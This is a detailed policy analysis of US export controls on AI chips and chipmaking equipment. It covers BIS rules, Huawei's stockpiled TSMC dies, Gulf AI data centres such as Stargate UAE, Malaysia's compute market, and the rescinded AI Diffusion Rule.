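Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) summarises the rule that BIS issued on 2 December 2024. The rule created eight new control categories covering chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory and related software and technology. It also extended US control over foreign-made tools. Under certain conditions, BIS can now control a foreign machine because it contains a chip that required American technology to make, as almost all modern machines do.

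BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries that have their own controls. American tool makers complain that this lets foreign rivals sell to customers that American firms have to refuse. Their complaint has the same logic as the case of Nvidia and AMD.

The rule also covered software keys, the codes that unlock or renew a program, so a Chinese designer with an old copy of restricted design software cannot avoid the controls by renewing the licence.

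In September 2025, BIS tried to close another gap, which let a chipmaker on the Entity List order tools through an unlisted subsidiary. Its Affiliates Rule would have applied the list's restrictions to any company that listed companies own by 50% or more (BIS, 2025). Applied Materials said the rule would cut its revenue by about $600 million in its next fiscal year. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after issuing it, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The gap helps the tool makers, but the government left it open mainly to get concessions from Beijing.

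In February 2026 Applied Materials also agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for breaking the older rules by sending equipment through South Korea to SMIC without licences. This was the maximum fine, twice the equipment's value of about $126 million.

### TSMC's dies and the foundry rules

TSMC was probably Huawei's most valuable supplier in recent years, although it has been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend processor. TSMC had apparently produced it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

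SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips, and it supplied much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. TSMC earned its usual fee and, on the public evidence, did not know that Huawei was the real customer. The dies helped Huawei more than taking a few orders away from Nvidia could have, because they relieved a supply shortage.

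BIS (2025) responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The first is for the designer to have approved or authorised status with BIS. The second is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest to what the chip can do. The third is for a packaging company on BIS's approved list to package the chip and make the attestation.

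The attestations depend mainly on transistor count, with a basic limit of 30 billion. An H100 has 80 billion. The test is easy to apply, but a determined buyer could split a large AI processor into smaller pieces and order each through a shell company.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped foundries from using the two attestation routes for designers in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, that now need licences for AI chips. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places, as Morrison Foerster notes. Foundries can now rely only on approved or authorised status for these designers. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which BIS may treat applicants as authorised for 180 days, according to BIS (2026).

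The change should make it harder to repeat the Sophgo scheme through a front company in Singapore, but it also affects chips that aren't made for data centres. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes, has about 19 billion transistors, well below the old limit. A Chinese phone or car company with a chip like that must now get BIS's approval or a licence, or find another factory.

Some of the cost falls on allies. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, as 이 reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), and small designers without approved status had been the main users of the closed routes. Samsung and South Korean packaging companies may lose these designers' business. Chinese designers that cannot use TSMC or Samsung are likely to turn to SMIC. That gives SMIC revenue and practice, as Huang would predict, but it also makes the designers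 compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced capacity.

### The satellite controls of 1999

Critics of export controls often cite the history of American satellite exports. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from the American company Loral crashed soon after launch. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had helped investigate Chinese launch failures. Congress feared that their advice would improve China's missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list from March 1999.

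The new controls applied to buyers everywhere. A French or Canadian operator needed a munitions licence for an American satellite, and American parts remained under US control even when built into a foreign satellite. European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed a model that contained no American parts on the munitions list. A Chinese rocket launched one in 2005.

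Industry figures show the American share of satellite exports falling from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter ten years later. The controls contributed to the fall, but European companies were already improving before 1999, and the telecoms crash of 2001 reduced orders for everyone. A 2007 government survey of American space companies put the sales they had lost to the controls at about $600 million a year, much less than the fall in market share might suggest. Congress changed the law at the end of 2012, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

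The controls kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, which considerably hurt China's launch business. China then built its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela, but it did not become the world market leader, and European companies benefited most from the controls.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker because European manufacturers in 1999 already had the skills, factories and suppliers to replace American satellites, while Huawei cannot get enough memory or buy the best lithography machines. A rival that depends on American or allied components is also less independent than it looks. Even Thales Alenia's satellite turned out to contain controlled American parts, and the company gave up the product line in 2013.

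The AI chip rules resemble the satellite controls more closely when they burden friendly buyers, as the new licence requirement for five countries does. Controls on chipmaking tools are even more similar, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in several kinds of equipment. If the US blocked a sale that Japan allowed, the Chinese factory would still get its machine and the American company would lose the revenue, much as American satellite makers did after 1999.

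## Large data centres in the Gulf states

In July 2026 BIS made it easier to sell AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and in November it made it harder to sell them to Malaysia and four other countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan some of the largest data centres outside the United States. Both have plenty of money and energy, and both do business with China. In December 2026 the UAE's first big site was nearly ready. Iran had attacked the UAE with drones and missiles earlier that year.

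### The deals of 2025

On a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Trump joined the UAE's president to unveil plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the first phase would be 1 gigawatt, and the Emirati AI company G42 would lead the consortium. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

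The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle run the data centre, according to ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the full gigawatt will match the computing power of about two million H100s. That is more than twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

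Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. At $40,000 each, the full 500,000 would bring in $20 billion a year, but BIS still had to license the sales.

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched the same month. Nvidia planned to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years. In November 2025 the companies raised this to up to 600,000 over three years, some of them for sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Fortune (2025) describes Humain's $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts and its partnership with Qualcomm for another 200 megawatts.

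The US government approved far fewer chips than these plans required. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, worth about $1.4 billion per company. That was 35% of G42's yearly share under the ceiling and 6% of Humain's three-year plan. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the slow pace of approvals to concerns across the US bureaucracy. The Commerce Department also reportedly delayed approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

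### Progress by December 2026

Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, has finished the two buildings that will hold Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. A year earlier, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gave a date a few months before the original target of the end of 2026. The buildings are roughly on time for the original target, but the computers are not yet in service.

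There is less public information about chips. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. One GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s at the 8-bit precision Epoch AI uses for this comparison, so the site would need roughly 100,000 GB300s. The November 2025 approval covered about a third of that number.

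Humain had planned to open data centres of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). Its first Nvidia chips arrived in December 2025. AMD (2026) announced in August that its systems were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, but did not say how many.

| Project | Owner or developer | Operator or users | Status in early December 2026 |
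| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42, which probably also owns the chips | OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and OpenAI is the user | Commissioning |
| Ajman, UAE, 100 MW | G42's Khazna | Not stated | Close to handover |
| Humain's AMD systems | Humain | Humain rents them to customers | Running, size not published |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | Humain | Government and business customers | Launched, size not published |
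| Humain's Nvidia expansion, 84 MW | Humain | 50 MW is for an unnamed US customer | First chips due in late 2026 |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia, first 100 MW of 1.5 GW | Humain and DataVolt | Not stated | Under construction |

The Ajman entry comes from MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026), and the Oxagon entry from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports the American customer's share of the Nvidia expansion. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the whole expansion at about 27,000 chips.

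American cloud companies also have their own machines in the UAE. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had US licences to import the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, but its finances suggest that these plans are far ahead of its equipment. On 8 November 2026 it signed a loan of up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and another of up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Buildings and chips for 25 megawatts would cost about $950 million at the rate Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, so Humain must either find more money or buy cheaper machines.

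### Capital, energy and speed

The Gulf appeals to American AI developers mainly because someone else pays for the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion. OpenAI can use the machines without raising that money itself, and Oracle gets a large site to operate. Nvidia and AMD gain customers outside the small group of American cloud companies that buy most of their chips.

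Energy is cheap in the Gulf states, and governments there can approve a site and connect it to the grid quickly. However, Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, only about two months less than in the United States.

The war probably removed this advantage. The same model adds six months to construction, 10% to building costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States. For a $37.9 billion campus, the premium alone would be about $190 million a year, slightly more than a one-gigawatt site would save if its electricity were two cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour.

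The Gulf governments may build anyway, because they want an industry to replace oil and need a lower return than a private investor would. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that both countries were going ahead in September and that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. If the owners accept low returns, American tenants could still get a good price.

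### The strategic argument

Supporters of the deals want the Gulf to build its AI industry on American technology and to invest some of its oil wealth in the United States. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to help pay for Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A country that depends on Nvidia for new chips, software updates and repairs also has a reason to keep its promises.

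The United States was in a strong bargaining position with the UAE. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it could hardly have supplied a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as well. Without American chips, the UAE would mostly be limited to a much smaller data centre for the next few years. That weakens any claim that the United States had to accept Emirati terms to keep Huawei out, although Huawei may have more chips to sell by 2030.

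Supplying American chips also does not guarantee that Gulf companies will run only American AI models on them. Fortune reports that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has spoken publicly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. These models run well on Nvidia chips.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from export-control groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or missiles. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also added the UAE to A:5, a group made up mainly of close US allies. BIS attributed the change to the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war against Iran and its work to prevent diversion.

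The UAE's removal from Country Group D:4 would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement that BIS was enforcing for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Some listed buyers can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets trusted recipients obtain many other sensitive goods without individual licences.

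| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No |
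| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other companies, unless listed | Licence | No |

Companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

Under the rule, an Emirati bank or the state oil company still needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of these chips to the country. Just Security made the rule sound broader, describing "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42 and writing that companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips.

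Just Security's description, "near-unfettered", is closer to the commercial reality, because the listed companies probably account for most of the UAE's demand and the rule does not limit how many chips they may buy. BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. However, the description leaves out that G42's approval expires and that buyers face restrictions on how they use the chips. Approved companies must also still comply with BIS's controls on military, weapons and other end uses in part 744 of its regulations.

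Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for similar terms.

### G42's ties to China

In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Officials feared that American technology could reach China through G42. The following month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both sides. Early in 2024 a G42 investment fund sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

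These steps addressed the most visible complaints. Outsiders can confirm that G42 sold its shares, but cannot easily tell whether it has ended every technical relationship with Huawei. There is no public evidence that G42 has sent restricted American chips to China. US officials may know more, and the Commerce Department has not refused G42 chips despite the intelligence warnings.

Under a BIS rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors.

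The missing definition matters because ownership and control can differ. Sheikh Tahnoon could sell most of G42's shares but keep special voting rights, or the company could register in Delaware without changing its owners. If American investors took real control, the US government could supervise the company more easily and reasonably count its data centres towards the American share of the world's compute, although they would still be in Abu Dhabi.

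### Smuggled chips, Chinese tenants and stolen models

The UAE is a major trading hub, which makes it useful to smugglers. BIS keeps an export control officer there and works with local authorities to watch for diversion. The largest known AI chip smuggling cases went through South-East Asia, but that may partly reflect where investigators looked.

G42 has a strong reason not to smuggle. If it bought 1,000 GB300s for $40 million and resold them in China for 1.5 to 2 times the price, it would make $20 million to $40 million, but it would risk its supply of chips for a campus worth almost a thousand times that purchase. An employee or a small contractor has much less to lose, so someone still has to count the machines. Counting is easier at a known site with an established operator than at a new company like Megaspeed.

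A Chinese company could also use the chips remotely. Just Security warned in July that the rule removed limits on remote access, because BIS had written those limits into licences that listed buyers no longer needed. BIS closed much of this gap in November by controlling rentals to Chinese companies. This control is part of the end-use rules that still bind approved buyers. G42 now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 200 GB300s can supply, but it can still rent them smaller amounts without one.

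Model weights are harder to protect than chips because a thief can steal them without removing anything from the building. Once OpenAI puts a model on servers in Abu Dhabi, someone with access to the weights could copy them over a fast connection in minutes. Encryption can hide the weights from the data centre owner's staff, but researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some hardware protections. OpenAI could keep its most valuable models in the United States, but Emirati customers would then get older or weaker ones.

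OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft, since its weights are among its most valuable property. But it would not suffer all the harm if China used a stolen model for cyberattacks, so the government has a reason to set its own security standards. The licences for earlier shipments included such standards, and Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built security and compliance systems to meet them. These companies have reason to keep the systems because they may need BIS's approval again, but the July rule does not list minimum standards for approved buyers.

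### Emirati leverage over American companies

The UAE's national security adviser controls the company that is Stargate UAE's landlord. The state also controls the power supply, building permits and visas for foreign engineers. In a dispute, it could slow an expansion, ask for access to data or press OpenAI to change the answers its products give Emirati users. There is no public evidence that it has done any of this to a data-centre tenant.

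The United States also has leverage over the UAE, which relies on American weapons and troops. If the UAE seized the campus, it would have trouble getting new chips and repairs, and the computers there would soon be outdated. These are good reasons to doubt that it would do so, but they are less likely to deter it from making smaller demands that no American president would want to fight over.

The risk to OpenAI depends on how much of its computing is in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts will provide about a quarter as much computing power as is planned for OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI could probably cope without them. The full gigawatt would provide about twice Abilene's planned computing power, and losing it would be much more serious unless OpenAI's American capacity had also grown.

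OpenAI can weigh its own risk of an interruption against the price G42 offers. It has less reason to consider the concessions the US government might make to keep the campus running, such as on arms sales or a later export rule. American companies with large operations in the UAE would also have a reason to lobby against new controls, so the UAE government can gain influence in Washington without making any threat.

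### Iranian attacks

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

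Iranian propaganda also presented Stargate UAE as a target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. No published account describes damage to the campus.

A data centre is an attractive target because it holds a lot of expensive equipment in a few buildings. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while Epoch AI values Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. An attacker can also shut down the computers without hitting them, by destroying the cooling or the power supply.

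Emirati officials began to revise the wider project soon after the attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans expected the first phase to continue with extra protection. They said the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country rather than one 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

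Spreading the sites out would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would make the project less suitable for training one very large model. Inspectors would also have more buildings to visit.

The war raised shipping and insurance costs and probably slowed construction, but it cannot explain every delay. Epoch AI notes that the similar building in Ajman was running more than a year late, and Khazna finished the first Stargate buildings only a few months after its pre-war target date.

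An American-run data centre in the Gulf adds to the compute under US control only while its machines work. Such data centres may also draw the United States further into defending the countries that host them. Just Security mentions earlier speculation that Gulf governments wanted the investments partly for that reason.

### What the United States received

The July rule brought new business to American chip and cloud companies, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The US government received promises about China and investment, along with Emirati support in the war. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) reports a renewed Emirati commitment to match investment in the UAE with investment in American AI infrastructure.

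Some of that money has arrived. In July a consortium including BlackRock and MGX completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data-centre company valued at $40 billion. *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the consortium then committed another $5 billion to the business. The purchase paid the previous owners, led by Australia's Macquarie, for an existing company and built nothing new. The $5 billion is better evidence of new American capacity, but it came from the whole consortium and is less than the estimated cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

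BIS also put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Official statistics show that Japan, the largest direct investor, had roughly $800 billion invested there at the end of 2024, so the Emirati figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of investment. BIS did not make G42's access to chips under the July rule depend on any particular amount of investment.

Just Security argues that the administration asked for too little, since the UAE "appears to have made no new security commitments" in July and offered no visible concessions over China or Russia. Critics also point to business ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family. The administration can reply that the UAE had already promised in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China and gave valuable help during the war. But the public cannot check the promise about China, and BIS gave up a useful way to enforce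 it when it stopped reviewing G42's purchases one by one. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS another chance to set conditions.

Trump has sent mixed messages about building data centres abroad. On 20 November 2026 he threatened American companies that do so, saying "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. MercoPress expects opposition from the companies and Congress (*Trump threatens to penalise tech companies that build data centres*, 2026). The tax might spare Stargate UAE, because G42 is paying for the buildings. It would more clearly apply to the Emirati data centres that Microsoft and Amazon build for themselves. BIS had exempted both companies from chip licences there four months before Trump's threat.

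## American and Chinese suppliers in the rest of the world

The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but most countries have not. Their data centres often combine American hardware with Chinese tenants or Chinese models. When Nvidia sells chips to an Indonesian company, most of the profit goes to California, but the sale does not determine whose cloud, models or applications will run on them.

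American chips abroad can strengthen China's AI ecosystem. A local company can download an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen and run it on Nvidia hardware. A Chinese cloud company can offer its services from the data centre that houses those chips. Engineers who learn on Chinese models and tools tend to keep using them. Chinese firms also earn money from foreign users and learn what those users want. The Shanghai developer MiniMax reported in its listing prospectus that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, although its total revenue was only about $53 million.

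### Malaysia, layer by layer

American and Chinese companies both rely heavily on Malaysia. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts, nearly a fifth of the total. The financing problems of autumn 2026 may have made the 2027 figure unattainable.

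The table traces two services down to the power supply: the assistant of Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, and a typical ByteDance product running on rented machines.

| Layer | Ryt Bank's assistant | A ByteDance service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Ryt Bank, part-owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL | ByteDance |
| Model | ILMU, a Malay-language model from YTL | ByteDance |
| Cloud | YTL | A local operator that rents machines to ByteDance |
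| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Building | YTL | DayOne, originally the foreign arm of China's GDS |
| Power | Tenaga Nasional, the state-controlled utility | Tenaga Nasional |

Nvidia and Tenaga Nasional earn money from both YTL's service and ByteDance's. YTL, which has a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia, keeps most of what its service earns above the chip layer. The local operator and DayOne collect rent from ByteDance's service, while ByteDance keeps the users, the data and the advertising or subscription revenue.

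Other companies compete to provide cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have data centres in Malaysia, and Alibaba opened its third there in July 2025. The suppliers also compete to train people. Microsoft promised AI training for 800,000 Malaysians, and Huawei said in 2025 that it would train 30,000 over three years. These are the companies' own targets, and a short online course may count towards them.

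Suppose again that an operator spends $50 million on 1,000 B200s with their servers and networking, and collects $27.6 million a year in rent. The table spreads the equipment cost over four years. Its other figures are based on an assumed power draw of 2 megawatts, an electricity price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour and a space cost of $125 per kilowatt a month.

| Recipient | $ million a year |
| --- | --- |
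| Nvidia and other equipment suppliers | 12.5 |
| Cloud operator, before staff, interest and tax | 10.2 |
| Owner of the building | 3.0 |
| Power company | 1.9 |
| Total | 27.6 |

These amounts do not change if the tenant replaces an American model with a Chinese one.

### Why Nvidia gains whichever model runs

Nvidia's revenue depends on how much computing its customers do, so it has little commercial reason to care who made the models they run. It began offering a ready-to-run version of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, within days of the model's release.

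Nvidia can earn more from a customer that uses a free Chinese model than from one that pays for an American model. Suppose a company has $50 million a year to spend on AI. If it spends $20 million licensing a model, it can rent about 980 Nvidia B200 chips with the rest, at $3.50 an hour each. If it downloads Qwen for free, it can rent about 1,630. Nvidia may earn even less when a customer chooses Google's Gemini, which Google runs largely on its own processors.

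Nvidia has some interest in the success of American models. A better model attracts more users, and serving them takes more chips. Nvidia also owns shares in some model developers.

When a foreign company chooses Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI or Anthropic loses a customer and the revenue and experience that would have helped improve its next model. Alibaba earns nothing directly from the download, but a programmer at the company learns to use Alibaba's tools and may later pay for its cloud services.

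The US government loses some tax revenue and influence, and it also worries about how Chinese models behave. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI systems, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did.

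Some fears about Chinese models apply only when a Chinese company hosts them. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, and the Chinese government cannot switch the model off. The bank can also retrain the model to change some of its answers. These are good reasons for a foreign government to prefer an open-weight Chinese model to an American service that the US government could restrict.

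### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of AI by limiting chip sales to most of the world. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited much the same security concerns as earlier chip controls, but also acknowledged the benefits of letting trusted users have advanced models.

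| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap on chips |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Malaysia and the UAE | A cap for each country, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s, 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, so the cap allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. India had the same cap as Malta. Chips below BIS's performance threshold, including the H20, did not count towards it.

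Buyers could get round the cap in several ways. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s without using any of the country's allowance by notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A Tier 2 company could also apply to become a trusted data-centre operator with its own allowance, which BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes as separate from the country's. CSIS puts that allowance at about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Applicants had to meet strict security standards and show that they were reducing their dependence on Chinese suppliers.

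American cloud companies could get a single approval covering data centres in many countries. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably put the company over the 7% limit.

The rule was meant to leave fewer spare chips in countries from which smugglers might send them to China, and to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need about 100,000 GB300s, but even the largest allowance for a trusted Tier 2 company would have covered only about 84,000 by the end of 2027.

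Some supporters of limits thought the rule covered too many countries. CNAS (2025) recommended keeping cap-like restrictions on countries that could overtake the United States, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and making small purchases easy elsewhere. That would have spared Poland and Portugal while still restricting the campuses in the Gulf.

### Would the caps have sent buyers to China?

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". The company argued that customers would not commit to an American cloud if they doubted it could supply them in later years. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that Beijing was using the rule to tell other countries that they "can't rely on the US" (Semafor, *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs*, 2025).

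Nvidia complained that the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". The European Union's first response, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, called Europe "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Neither statement predicted that buyers would turn to China. The commissioners were partly objecting to unequal treatment. The caps applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). A German company could have bought chips freely while a Polish competitor in the single market could not.

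Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome. It wanted the government to remove the caps, which limited its expansion, but keep the security standards. CSIS notes that large cloud companies already routinely met many of those standards, while companies in Tier 2 countries would have found them harder and more expensive to meet. Microsoft's proposal would therefore have removed the rule that burdened it most and kept standards that were a greater burden for smaller competitors.

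The prediction about China was weak as applied to the first few years. CSIS did not expect Huawei and other Chinese firms to replace Nvidia's chips in the short term, and Huawei still cannot make enough chips for its customers in China. A country that had used up its allowance would mostly have had to wait or rent compute elsewhere.

Microsoft compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei won customers around the world. Once a country has installed a supplier's equipment, removing it is slow and expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* puts the cost of Britain's decision to remove Huawei's 5G equipment at $650 million, with seven years to finish the work. But Huawei had plenty of good, cheap 5G equipment to sell. The comparison will fit AI chips better if Huawei has a surplus of them to export by 2030.

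CSIS expected a slower reaction, in which Tier 2 countries might cooperate to build AI systems that were less advanced but depended less on Washington. The rule could also have pushed them in this direction because it controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted any with published weights. That gave companies in capped countries a reason to use open-weight models, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

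The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, so no one can check these predictions. The agency promised to replace the rule with a "bold, inclusive strategy" for trusted countries (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025), but it now requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main alternative was to help companies sell more abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched in October. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* notes that one goal is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries.

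The programme addresses the weakness of selling chips alone by having consortia of companies offer packages of hardware, data services, models, cybersecurity and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. If a foreign health ministry bought a complete package, American companies would supply the model its doctors used as well as the chips.

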